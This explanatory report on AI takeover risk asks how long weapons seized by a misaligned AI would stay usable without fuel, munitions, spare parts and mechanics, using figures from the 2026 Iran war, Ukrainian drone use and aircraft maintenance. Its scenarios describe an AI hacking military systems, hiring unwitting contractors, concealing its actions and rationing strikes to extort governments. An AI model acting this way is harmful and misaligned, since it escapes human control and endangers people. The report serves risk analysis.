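# How long seized weapon systems stay usable without fuel, spare parts, munitions and human support

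## Why might seized weapons be of use only for a short time?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some people who study AI catastrophe fear that such a system could take control of states' weapons, such as drones, aircraft, ships and missiles. In the usual scenario, rival states race to acquire networked and autonomous weapons and give AI systems a growing role in operating them. A misaligned system then gains control of some of these weapons, either by hacking them or because officers have already given it authority over them, and uses them to attack people or extract concessions.

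Sceptics argue that weapons need people to refuel, rearm and repair them, and would soon stop working if those people stopped work. On this view, an AI that seized weapons would have only a short time in which to hurt people or make them obey.

A seized force is a set of weapons under the control of someone other than their lawful commanders, whether or not those commanders know it. The seizer is whoever has taken control, which is a misaligned AI in this scenario and a government or an armed group in the historical cases. Usable time is how long a weapon or fleet can still do its military task after outside support stops.

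It is unclear how likely such a seizure is. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), China and Russia have set 2028–2030 as targets for major military automation. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that even wars outside the great-power rivalry could push governments to deploy AI systems hastily and give them riskier permissions, such as the power to issue commands without human approval. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and concede that war might instead make commanders more cautious, since the failure of an unpredictable system can be a military disaster. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the AI does not need to break in, because states invite it into decisions about war and actions within war in response to a perceived threat, which the sellers of such systems may have exaggerated.

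Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have studied a related case, the hijacking of machines already in civilian use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of an AI-enabled adversary. It counts a misaligned AI among the possible attackers but does not cover robots that an enemy state builds for war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a tabletop exercise in which rogue AI agents take over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The players, who included current and former US officials, wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could do it. If the sceptics are right about supply, that inability matters less, because the machines will stop anyway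 without people to maintain and resupply them.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Weapons need continuing inputs, such as fuel and repairs, to go on doing their military task.
2. People and firms outside the seizer's control provide those inputs.
3. Those people and firms would stop providing them to a seized force.
4. Without the inputs, the weapons would fail before the seizer had gained anything lasting.

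Premises 1 and 2 describe how most armed forces work today, and hardly anyone would dispute them for a fighter jet or a warship. Premise 3 is a prediction about people, and it assumes that suppliers know a force has been seized, since they can't refuse to support it otherwise. In the RAND exercise, a game week passes between the first attacks and the finding that AI agents were behind them. The designers scripted that week, so it doesn't estimate how long detection would take, but it illustrates why usable time, which starts when support stops, may begin well after the seizure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points out that a rogue AI that still depended on human labour could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks. Those contractors may never learn who the customer is.

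Premise 4 compares how long the weapons stay usable with how long the seizer needs them. A sceptic who shows that seized drones would fail within ten days still has to show that the seizer needs them for longer than that, since some seizers might need them only for an afternoon. The premises can also hold for one kind of weapon and fail for another, so a single conclusion about all seized weapons is unlikely to be useful.

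### Five inputs and the shortest clock

The inputs that weapons need fall into five groups: fuel or electricity, munitions, spare parts, skilled maintainers, and communication links and data. A large armed drone needs all five. It is a propeller aircraft that takes off from an air base runway while a crew steers it from a ground station.

Fuel runs the drone's engine, which also drives a generator that powers the radio and cameras. Small drones use batteries, so they need electricity instead of fuel. Munitions, usually guided missiles or bombs carried under the wings, let the aircraft attack as well as observe, but it must return for more once it has released them. Spare parts replace components that wear out with use, from tyres and brakes to pumps and electronics. Skilled maintainers fit those parts and also inspect, refuel and rearm the aircraft between flights. Satellite or radio links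 carry commands to the drone and video back, so someone can direct it from a distance. Navigation signals fix its position, and the crew or software uses stored maps and target information to decide where to send it.

An AI could plausibly do the crew's part of the work, which consists of reading screens and sending commands, but filling a fuel tank requires a person or a robot capable of the same manual work.

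Military planners measure a stock in days of supply, which is the stock divided by the amount used per day at a stated rate of activity. In an invented example, a base with 60,000 litres of fuel, whose drones burn 5,000 litres a day, has twelve days of fuel. If the base also holds 40 missiles and the drones fire eight a day, it has five days of missiles. After the fifth day, the drones can be used only for surveillance until the fuel runs out. The shortest-clock rule is that a weapon is usable only until the first essential input runs out. If *S* is the stock of an input and *r* is the rate at which the force uses it, usable time is the smallest value of *S*/*r* among the essential inputs.

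The numbers that go into this rule are hard to estimate. The rate of use is partly the seizer's choice. If the seizer halves the flying, the fuel lasts 24 days, and if it only threatens to fire the missiles, they last as long as they stay in working order. What counts as essential depends on the task, since a drone with no missiles left can still watch a road. How long one supply lasts can also depend on another. If a shortage of parts grounds some of the drones, the fuel lasts longer for the rest.

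Two of the five inputs, mechanics' labour and the satellite link, can hardly be stockpiled. Dividing stock by rate of use therefore gives no answer for them, and what matters is how long the weapon keeps working after they stop. A remotely steered drone that loses its link is immediately useless as a weapon, unless its onboard software can finish the task alone. Without mechanics, the drone is usable until it next needs manual work, which for an aircraft is when it lands. Even a drone at a base with full fuel tanks and a full magazine may thus be usable for only one flight. This is the strongest argument that seized weapons would be useful only briefly, and a planner who counted only fuel and missiles would miss it.

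If some mechanics stay with a seized fleet, they can take working parts from one grounded aircraft to repair others, a practice called cannibalization. The fleet then shrinks over time, whereas a single aircraft would stop working. How long a fleet stays usable therefore depends on how many working weapons the seizer needs.

### The same argument about extinction

Similar claims appear in the debate over whether AI could kill everyone. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a superior intelligence strikes all humans dead in the same second. In an essay replying to him, the research group AI Impacts argued that making the other side lose isn't enough to win a conflict, because both sides can lose. An AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because humans run the power plants on which AI systems depend. The chips that run those systems last about five to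 seven years, and making new ones takes a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step and much knowledge that engineers carry in their heads. The lifetime of the chips hardly matters, though, if the grid fails first.

AI Impacts argued that a very capable AI might work out how to run all this alone, but that it could not be sure without practice, and humans would find it much easier to notice an AI rehearsing chip manufacture or grid maintenance than one lying about its goals. This assumes that the AI has long-term goals for which its survival matters. Some readers were unpersuaded. One of them, commenting on the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), suggested that the AI might keep a fraction of humanity at work, or might start with enough automated industry to have years to learn repair.

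*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes this dependence more formally, modeling humans and AI systems as two interacting populations. In the model, an AI population that relies entirely on humans to restore it can last only as long as those humans do, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep growing while humans decline.

The AI Impacts essay is about the AI's own hardware, not weapons it has seized. In the story the essay attacks, premise 3 holds automatically because the people who would supply the AI are dead. The mechanics and fuel suppliers of a seized force are alive, so the premise holds only if they decide to stop. Other people may meanwhile keep running the power plants that supply the AI's data centres, so the AI could well outlast its weapons.

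RAND reached a similar condition by another route in its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being, and concluded that it would need four things:

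- an objective of causing extinction;
- command of whatever machinery would do the killing, for instance nuclear launch systems or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

An AI that lacked any one of these, the team concluded, would fail.

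### Why leverage may need less

Both arguments concern extinction, which is an unusually demanding goal because an AI that means to outlive humanity has to keep itself going indefinitely. A seizer that wants to force a government to give way, or to destroy something that nobody can rebuild, may need its weapons for only a few days. The RAND team judged that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, so the attack would fall short of extinction. Vermeer still calls such an attack cataclysmic, and it would not require anyone to resupply the missiles.

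Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all real influence over the future. They stress that showing how AI could cause severe disruption falls short of showing how it could cause any of these outcomes. The distinction limits what sceptics can conclude, because proof that an AI could not finish humanity off without human help leaves open how much it could do, or extort, while the help lasted. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that stopping the source of a harm can prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences. If a drone fleet runs out of fuel on the sixth day, any damage it did in the first five remains.

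Some writers doubt that a successful AI would need to do without people at all. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that AI systems could not kill everyone and survive until they could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. But she thinks it plausible that they could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI already in control could order people to do its work and would have no reason to hurry. In both accounts, AI would take control before it became independent of people, if it ever did. It remains unclear whether a brief use of armed force could win that control, as it sometimes does for coup plotters and, in some forecasts, for plotters helped by AI.

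This does not refute the sceptic, but the result of the extinction debate does not carry over to the weapons argument, which has to stand on its own four premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where one guest had argued that AI would die out if civilisation collapsed because it would lack human infrastructure. It found that speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly because their causal beliefs and forecasts differed. The premises about seized weapons are also causal claims and forecasts, and they can be tested against evidence from logistics and military history.

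Premise 1 is weakest for weapons that can go months or years without upkeep. Premise 2 would fail if automated supply and repair could replace the people who now do that work. Premise 3 would fail if those people kept working, whether out of ignorance, for pay or under threat. Premise 4 requires estimates of how long the seizer needs the weapons and how long they stay usable. The first depends on the seizer's goal. The second depends on how soon fuel and munitions run out, how fast weapons break down without parts and mechanics, and what abilities they lose without data and communication links. The record of real forces that lost their suppliers can help check estimates of all three factors.

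## How soon would fuel and munitions run out?

A force uses up fuel and munitions as it fights, so the days-of-supply calculation suits these two inputs best. The air war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides unusually good figures for munitions. US forces fired some of their most advanced missiles at a high rate for 39 days before a ceasefire, and outside analysts have since estimated how many they fired and how many they had at the start.

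### Missile stocks in the 2026 war with Iran

The main estimates come from *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because the US government keeps its missile inventories secret, CSIS estimated them by adding up two decades of deliveries from public budget documents, then subtracting 5 per cent for training and testing and the missiles used in earlier wars. For the number fired, it relied on Pentagon statements, data from Gulf states and press reports. The estimates are probably good, because three people familiar with the Pentagon's internal figures confirmed them to CNN, according to Winkie's *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted*.

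The Patriot is a ground-launched interceptor that destroys incoming missiles and aircraft. Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), which reproduces the CSIS figures, gives a prewar stock of 2,330 Patriot missiles, of which US forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430, or 27 to 37 a day. At that rate, the whole stock would last 64 to 86 days. About a thousand of the 2,330 were an older version, and the rest were the current PAC-3 MSE. The table repeats this calculation for the other missiles that CSIS studied, using figures from Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) for strike missiles. The last column shows how long the United States would need to return to its prewar stock, as estimated in Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, another CSIS study.

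| Missile | Stock before the war | Fired in 39 days | Days the stock would last at that rate | Time to refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (ground-launched interceptor) | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 64–86 | three years or more |
| THAAD (ground-launched interceptor, longer range) | 360 | 190–290 | 48–74 | over three years (end of 2029) |
| SM-3 (ship-launched interceptor) | 410 | 130–250 | 64–123 | two to three years (early 2029) |
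| SM-6 (ship-launched, mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles) | 1,160 | 190–370 | 122–238 | two to three years (early 2029) |
| Tomahawk (ship-launched cruise missile) | over 3,100 | over 1,000 | about 120 | over four years (late 2030) |
| JASSM (air-launched cruise missile) | 4,400 | over 1,100 | about 156 | several months to a year |
| PrSM (ground-launched strike missile) | 90 | 40–70 | 50–88 | several months to a year |

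The size of some of these stocks is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) gives 452 THAAD interceptors at the start of the war, which would extend the estimate of how long they would last to between 61 and 93 days. On either count, the richest armed force in the world had enough of its best missiles to last weeks or months, and it needs years to replace most of them.

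The slow production of Patriots and Tomahawks weakens the sceptical argument about seized weapons. According to Winkie, the Pentagon was receiving about 20 new Patriots and 15 new Tomahawks a month in 2026, and a month's delivery of either would replace less than one day's average firing. A force that seized these missiles and lost all access to the factories would therefore lose very little in the first few months, because the lawful owner also fights from stock. Losing access to new production matters much more for cheap weapons that factories make by the thousand.

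This calculation is also a poor forecast. If US forces had kept firing Patriots at the average rate of the first 39 days, they would have run out in May 2026. Instead, there was a ceasefire, followed by months of smaller exchanges. By late July, the stock had fallen below 1,000, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports figures from the same study that suggest it may have been as low as 759. In November, it was about a third of the prewar level, according to a further CSIS update reported in John's *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (2026).

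The rate of fire fell steeply during the 39 days, so the average understates early use. CSIS counts more than 2,000 Iranian drones and over 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. A week into the war, drone launches had dropped by 83 per cent and missile launches by 90 per cent, so the defenders needed fewer interceptors. US forces relied heavily on long-range missiles until they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, then turned to cheaper bombs. They hit more than 13,000 targets in all but fired only about 2,200 Tomahawks, JASSMs and PrSMs, so the cheaper weapons must have hit most of the targets.

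Because of those cheaper weapons, CSIS concluded that the United States could continue the war under any plausible scenario. A JDAM guidance kit, which turns an ordinary bomb into a precise one, costs about $66,000, whereas a JASSM with the same explosive power costs $2.6 million. Stocks of ordinary bombs and shells remain large. But the cheaper weapons have a shorter range. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the shortage may push US forces back to munitions that reach less than 300 miles. Relying on these weapons would be worse for a seizer than for an air force, because an aircraft that drops short-range bombs has to fly close to its target, risk being shot down, and return to a base where somebody loads new bombs.

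A shortage can restrict a force long before it runs out of missiles. In July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a lack of interceptors. Hundreds of Patriot interceptors remained, but a commander who expects retaliation has to keep enough in reserve to defend against it. A seizer that could suffer retaliation would face the same problem.

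### What one ship or battery carries

National munitions totals overstate what any part of a force can use. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* describes how munitions go into a bunker after production and come out only for a war or at the end of their service life. A missile in a bunker is not connected to any network that an AI could break into, and people have to move, check and load it. Without their help, an AI could use only the munitions already in the launchers.

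The whole US stock of Tomahawks would have lasted about four months at the wartime rate, but CSIS calculates that the thousand or so the Navy fired could be nearly all those available in the region. The ships there may therefore have nearly emptied their launchers in 39 days, while two thirds of the national stock remained unfired elsewhere. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks, and each of the Navy's four converted ballistic-missile submarines carries up to 154. If a single ship had to match the whole campaign's rate of about 26 a day, a fully loaded submarine would run out in six days and a destroyer with 61 in a little over two.

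A warship that has fired all its missiles has to return to port to reload. The missiles sit in vertical cells in the deck, and each arrives in a long canister. At the pier, special equipment tilts the canister upright, hoists it above the ship and lowers it into its cell. Many ports lack that equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *Picatinny's Navy Detachment part of historic first-time test at sea*. The US Navy hoped to rearm warships at sea by 2027, and in October 2024 a crew loaded a test canister into the cruiser USS Chosin while it was under way off San Diego, Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test* (2024) reports. This method would help a seizer less than a navy, because it still requires a second ship full of missiles and sailors willing to transfer them.

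Ground-based launchers have similar limits. A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, or 48 shots before it needs reloading. At the rate of the whole US campaign, five to seven interceptors a day, a single battery would run out in seven to ten days. Each battery also depends on a single radar, and the United States has received only 13 of them. Small Wars Journal points out that interceptors are useless without a radar, so an opponent who destroys it can disable the battery even if most of its interceptors are unused.

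Aircraft carry the smallest loads relative to what they can fire over a campaign. Bombers flying from British bases delivered many of the JASSMs used in the Iran war, and each returned after one load. If ground crews refuse to rearm a seized bomber, it cannot draw on the national stock of 4,400 JASSMs.

### How fast an army uses up small drones

FPV drones are small, cheap drones that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera and usually destroys in the attack. Because the drone is itself the munition, a force that depends on FPV drones needs a constant supply of new ones. Ukraine's army, the leading example, used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, up from about 10,000 a month in 2024, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers.

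The 2024 figure looks too low. *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW, says Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types that year, and the army is unlikely to have left most of them unused. The two sources also disagree about 2025. Molloy puts output at 4.5 million FPVs, whereas OSW expected 4.5 million drones of all types, including a little over two million FPVs. OSW's number fits better with the rate of use, since two million a year is about 170,000 a month. If OSW is right, Ukraine uses FPVs about as fast as it makes them, and front-line units with no reserve would run short within weeks of a halt in production. Molloy thought manufacturers could double their output in 2026 if foreign funding continued.

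OSW estimates that a single brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs about 2,500 a month. A seized depot of 10,000 would last four months at the rate a brigade needs, or 20 months at 500 a month. OSW also estimates that between 60 and 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, so 10,000 drones might destroy between 2,000 and 4,000 targets.

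However, the drones in the depot might have become easy to stop long before it was empty. Russia and Ukraine both use jammers, transmitters that drown out the radio signal between drone and pilot, and OSW cites an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 per cent of all drones in 2024. Each side responds by changing its drones' radios. In 2023, most Ukrainian FPVs used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so jammers built for the old bands missed many of them. Molloy describes cycles of innovation that last weeks, and one interviewee recalled that the hardware, software, circuit boards and frequencies had all changed within a year, so a drone that left the factory a year ago may carry a radio that every jammer at the front can block.

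Some designs avoid this problem. In the summer of 2024 Russia introduced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and it used them in large numbers from early 2025. These drones have no radio link to jam, so they should become obsolete more slowly in storage. Drones that can finish the last few hundred metres by image recognition have a similar advantage, although OSW judged in 2025 that this technology still needed work. More importantly, a stored drone becomes obsolete only against an opponent with up-to-date jammers. Molloy found gaps in jamming coverage even along the Ukrainian front. A police force or an unprepared city would have far less protection, and a year-old FPV drone might still work well there.

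Weather can shorten the usable time of battery-powered drones much more abruptly. Temperatures in Ukraine fell to −20°C in early 2026, and Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* reports that the cold cut the flight time of the FPVs that hunt Russian attack drones. Pilots kept the interceptors warm until launch and avoided full power until the battery had heated up. Fog, snow and rain made matters worse. The long-range drones they were chasing suffered less, because their fuel-burning engines generate heat. These problems pass when the weather improves, but a seizer that needed its drones on a particular winter night could find most of them useless.

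The pilots' routine also shows how much handling these weapons need. An FPV drone in a crate is switched off, so a hacker can't reach it. Someone has to unpack it, attach a battery and an explosive charge, and set it out for launch. A large stock of small drones is therefore less valuable to an AI without helpers than to an ordinary armed group.

### Fuel and electricity

How long a full tank of fuel lasts depends heavily on the vehicle and how it is used. An F-35A fighter carries about 18,500 pounds of fuel internally, enough for two or three hours of flight. An M1 Abrams tank holds about 500 US gallons (1,900 litres), enough to travel roughly 265 miles. That fuel lasts a little over eight hours if the tank is driving hard across country, burning about 60 gallons an hour, or two days if it is standing still with its turbine running, burning about ten.

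Warships can run longer on a load of fuel. A destroyer of the US Navy's Arleigh Burke class typically uses at least 1,000 gallons an hour, according to Popular Science's *What Kind Of Gas Mileage Can You Get From A Naval Warship?*. Consumption rises steeply with speed, because more of the ship's power goes into making waves. At a steady 20 knots, the ship has a range of about 4,400 nautical miles, which it covers in about nine days. It can stay at sea considerably longer if it slows down or drifts.

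Drifting saves only the fuel used for propulsion, though. In the 2012 fiscal year, the average ship of this class burned about 76,000 barrels of fuel under way, including about 56,000 for propulsion. Most of the rest presumably ran the generators that power the radars, computers and cooling. A destroyer that stops moving but keeps its radars on to detect attackers may therefore still burn about a quarter of its usual fuel, while a parked fighter burns none.

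Stocks on shore can be far larger. The US Navy's Red Hill depot in Hawaii, which the military emptied after a leak in 2021, had room for about 250 million gallons. A full depot of that size could keep ten destroyers moving for nearly three years if each burned 1,000 gallons an hour. Most bases hold far less. A large store extends usable time only if the fuel can get from the depot into the ship or aircraft, and people now connect the hoses, run the pumps and drive the trucks. Without them, robots would have to be able to do this work.

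Fuel also does not go bad quickly enough to matter in most scenarios. Diesel and jet fuel slowly oxidise, and water at the bottom of a tank allows the growth of microbes that clog filters. Both fuels normally keep for a year or more in a clean, dry tank with the usual additives. Heat and neglect shorten that time, so if nobody tests a depot's fuel or drains the water from its tanks, the fuel may stop engines well before the tanks are empty.

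To stay powered, battery-powered drones need only a working charger and a little electricity, rather than fuel depots and tankers. If a drone's battery holds 200 watt-hours, a hundred full charges take 20 kilowatt-hours, which is less than the average American home uses in a day. A few solar panels or a small generator could supply that, so an opponent could not ground the drones just by cutting off the grid. This helps most with drones that return from their missions, such as those that watch a road or drop small bombs. An FPV drone that explodes on its target needs only one charge, so the supply of drones runs out before the electricity does. Someone also has to plug in or swap the batteries, unless the drone can land on an automatic charging station.

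### Who sets the rate of use?

These estimates assume that the weapons keep fighting, but a seizer that wants obedience might rarely need to fire. The hypothetical drone base described earlier would use up its 40 missiles in five days of steady attacks. If the seizer instead destroyed one target a week and threatened to destroy the next, the missiles would last 40 weeks. If the first strike was frightening enough, the seizer might not need a second, and something other than munitions, probably maintenance, would then limit how long the weapons stayed usable.

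Rationing is the main reason not to infer from the Iran figures that a seized force would be harmless within weeks. Real commanders also ration their weapons. US forces saved their cruise missiles once cheaper bombs could do the job. During an earlier campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to CSIS, the US Navy used fewer of its expensive interceptors as its crews got better at shooting down drones and missiles by cheaper means.

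Restraint works best with weapons that use up no supplies while held ready and that an opponent can't easily reach, such as a missile in a hidden launcher, at least until age makes it unreliable. It works poorly with a drone circling over a city, because the threat lasts only as long as the fuel. To keep one aircraft overhead at all times, the seizer would need several, since others would be on the way, refuelling or under repair. Keeping the drone on the ground saves fuel but gives people in the city time to scatter or attack its base.

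Defensive weapons leave their owner much less choice, because the attacker largely decides how many interceptors the defender has to fire. In the first four days of the war, Iran launched about 125 ballistic missiles a day. If the defenders had used only Patriot interceptors and fired two at each missile, they would have needed 250 a day, and the entire prewar stock of 2,330 would have lasted just over nine days. With launches down by 90 per cent, as they were after a week, the same stock would have lasted about three months. This example exaggerates the load on the Patriots, because other interceptors and allied forces shared the work.

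An opponent can also exploit the price gap between interceptors and drones. A Patriot costs about $3.9 million, while LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian attack drone, costs about $35,000. US forces mostly refused to fire Patriots at drones, but they had too few cheap interceptors and sometimes used air-to-air missiles costing $1 million each. A defender can save ammunition by letting some attacks through, and Park expected that dwindling stocks might force the United States and its partners to take that risk more often. An AI with no population to protect might take it more readily than a government. But the AI would still have to defend its launchers and the computers it ran on if an opponent could reach them, and the opponent would target these.

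Launchers and aircraft held for attack are also limited in number, and an opponent can destroy them before they fire. By August 2026, the United States had lost roughly a quarter of its MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that need a runway and a crew, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A seizer losing weapons at that rate would have a reason to use the rest early. The threat would then be most dangerous as the stock was shrinking, and attacking a seized force to exhaust it could provoke the strikes the attack was meant to prevent.

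A government that refuses to obey forces the seizer to carry out its threat or back down, even if the government never attacks. Carrying out the threat uses up munitions, and backing down makes the next threat less believable. How often the seizer can respond with force depends on the number of loaded weapons and how much harm each can do. With a ship carrying 61 cruise missiles, it can punish a long series of refusals, but with a drone carrying two bombs, it can punish only one or two before it needs a ground crew to rearm it.

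## How fast do weapons break down without spare parts and mechanics?

Breakdowns are harder to predict than shortages of fuel and munitions, because a planner can count how much fuel and ammunition is left. How much a breakdown matters depends on whether someone can repair it. The best evidence is on aircraft, which need more work between uses than most weapons and whose faults air forces record in detail.

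### From landing to the next take-off

When a combat aircraft lands, ground crew block its wheels, make safe any weapons it has brought back, and check it for leaks, worn tyres, loose panels and engine damage. The pilot reports how it behaved. Pyles and Shulman (1995), in *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm*, describe the code that US aircrews used for these reports in the 1991 war with Iraq. Code 1 meant that the aircraft needed no work, Code 2 that it had faults but could fly its next mission, and Code 3 that it needed repair first. The Air Force calls a Code 3 report a break. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and the break rate is the share of sorties that end in a break.

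Mechanics then look for the cause. Built-in sensors may point to a particular unit, but some faults take far longer to trace. Testing one of the radar-jamming pods that fighters carried in 1991 usually took more than 18 hours, and a repair typically needed several tests. Once the mechanics know which unit has failed, they replace it with a working one from the store and check that the system runs. Other crews refuel the aircraft and load its weapons. Finally, a qualified person signs the maintenance record. An AI with access to the record could enter that signature, but the access would not let it do the physical work.

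All this is line maintenance, the routine servicing and part-swapping done at the operating base. Depot maintenance takes place at specialised plants, where workers strip whole aircraft to look for cracks and corrosion and repair the failed units that bases send in. A fleet can usually put off its overhauls for months, but the lack of repaired units would affect it sooner. *Examination of E-3 AWACS Readiness Spares Kit Adequacy During Operation Allied Force* (McCormick, 2000) cites an Air Force figure of just under 22 days for a typical repair cycle in 1997. At that pace, a base that sent its broken units to a closed depot would start to go without the repaired units it expected after about three weeks.

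Aircraft without a pilot on board still need nearly all of this work. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, flies in patrols that keep one aircraft in the air around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff for one Reaper or older MQ-1 Predator patrol at about 170 people. That number is several years old, since the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the Air Force once flew 60 patrols a day with people from more than 30 career fields, including maintainers, intelligence staff and weather forecasters. At 170 people each, 60 patrols would need about 10,000 people.

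An AI could plausibly replace many of the people needed for a drone patrol. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a patrol by the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, took about 260 people, about 160 of whom analysed images. The other 100 or so would include the ground staff, whom an AI couldn't replace.

The Air Force has been automating the Reaper's flying. Reapers used to need a set of pilots near the runway for take-off and landing, but the current version can do both automatically, according to Task & Purpose. One operator can now control up to three of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* adds that the crew normally sits in the United States, so fewer people have to deploy abroad. These changes would make a seized Reaper's first flight easier if someone had already fuelled and armed it, but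 people would still have to prepare it for another flight.

### How a fleet shrinks

A simple model shows how quickly breakdowns could use up a fleet. Suppose that a share *b* of sorties ends in a fault that grounds the aircraft, and that mechanics can fix a share *r* of those faults. Each round of sorties then permanently removes a share *b*(1 − *r*) of the aircraft still flying. If the fleet starts with *N*₀ aircraft, the number left after *s* sorties each is

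*N* = *N*₀(1 − *b*(1 − *r*))^*s*

The table below gives the number of sorties per aircraft after which half the fleet is grounded. The values are illustrative and do not describe any real aircraft.

| Share of faults that mechanics can fix (*r*) | 1 sortie in 10 ends in a grounding fault (*b* = 0.10) | 1 sortie in 5 ends in a grounding fault (*b* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
| Half | 14 | 7 |
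| 80 per cent | 34 | 17 |
| 95 per cent | 138 | 69 |

How many days a fleet lasts depends on how often it flies. US fighters in the 1991 war averaged one sortie a day, and those that stayed at home averaged about half that. With *b* at 0.10 and no repairs, half the fleet would be unusable in a week at the wartime pace or in about two weeks at the peacetime pace. If mechanics fixed 80 per cent of faults, losing half the fleet would take about five weeks of daily flying. A seizer could extend any of these periods by flying less.

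The model assumes that somebody refuels and rearms the aircraft after every flight, even in the row with no repairs, so it describes a seizer that has kept some people at work. How well those people repair the aircraft then matters a great deal. Halving the break rate roughly doubles the life of the fleet, but raising the share of repaired faults from 80 to 95 per cent quadruples it. The sceptic's claim that the fleet would be grounded within days holds only if repair work stops almost completely.

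### Cannibalization

Mechanics who run out of spare parts can still take them from grounded aircraft. If 12 of a squadron's 24 aircraft are grounded, each by a different failed part, mechanics can use one of the 12 to supply the working parts that the other 11 need. The squadron then has 23 aircraft that can fly, compared with 12 if nobody can swap the parts.

How much cannibalization helps depends on which parts fail. If all 12 aircraft lack the same fuel pump, none can supply it, and all 12 stay on the ground. If every aircraft needs one of each part, a fleet of *N* can fly *N* − *m* aircraft, where *m* is the number missing the part in shortest supply. Cannibalization therefore works well when different parts fail on different aircraft, but badly when the same part wears out across the fleet. It also works better in large fleets. In 1991, the US Air Force sent almost all of its F-117A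 stealth aircraft, and of two other types, to the Gulf War. That left few at home to strip, and those types had special difficulty getting spares.

Each swap also takes extra labour, because mechanics have to work on two aircraft to repair one. The US Air Force nevertheless relies on the practice in normal times. According to McCormick, mechanics took parts from E-3 radar aircraft in depot maintenance 142 times in fiscal year 1998. Air Combat Command's *Readiness Spares Package Deployment* (2026) tells units to discuss cannibalization with their mechanics a month before deploying, to fill gaps in the parts kits they take with them. Iran's air force used the same method over a much longer period to keep American-built fighters flying after it lost its supplier.

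### What the spares kits cover

A US Air Force unit goes to war with a kit of spare parts, called a readiness spares package, to keep its aircraft flying until resupply arrives. Planners usually assume 30 days. The pilotless Reaper has a kit too. These kits are the closest thing air forces have to an official estimate of how long aircraft stay usable without outside parts.

Planners use a computer model to choose the kit's contents. The model adds parts in order of how much each improves aircraft availability for its cost, until it reaches the availability target or the budget runs out. The 1991 target for fighters was to keep 75 per cent of aircraft able to perform all their missions through a 30-day war without resupply. In the decay model, a squadron flying once a day meets that target only if it loses less than one per cent of its aircraft per round of sorties. If one sortie in ten ends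 in a grounding fault, mechanics would have to fix about 90 per cent of the faults. The 30-day figure therefore depends on a full kit and a working repair crew.

Spare-parts kits are often incomplete. Over the 1990s, the E-3's kits held on average between 72 and 83 per cent of the parts they were supposed to contain. *Advancing Combat Support to Sustain Agile Combat Employment Concepts* (Leftwich, Hastings and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force in the Pacific, examines the kit for a squadron of 24 F-15C fighters. It estimates daily demand for each part by multiplying the part's failure rate per flying hour by the number of aircraft, the sorties per day and the hours per sortie, then uses that demand to work out how many days the kit's stock of the part would last.

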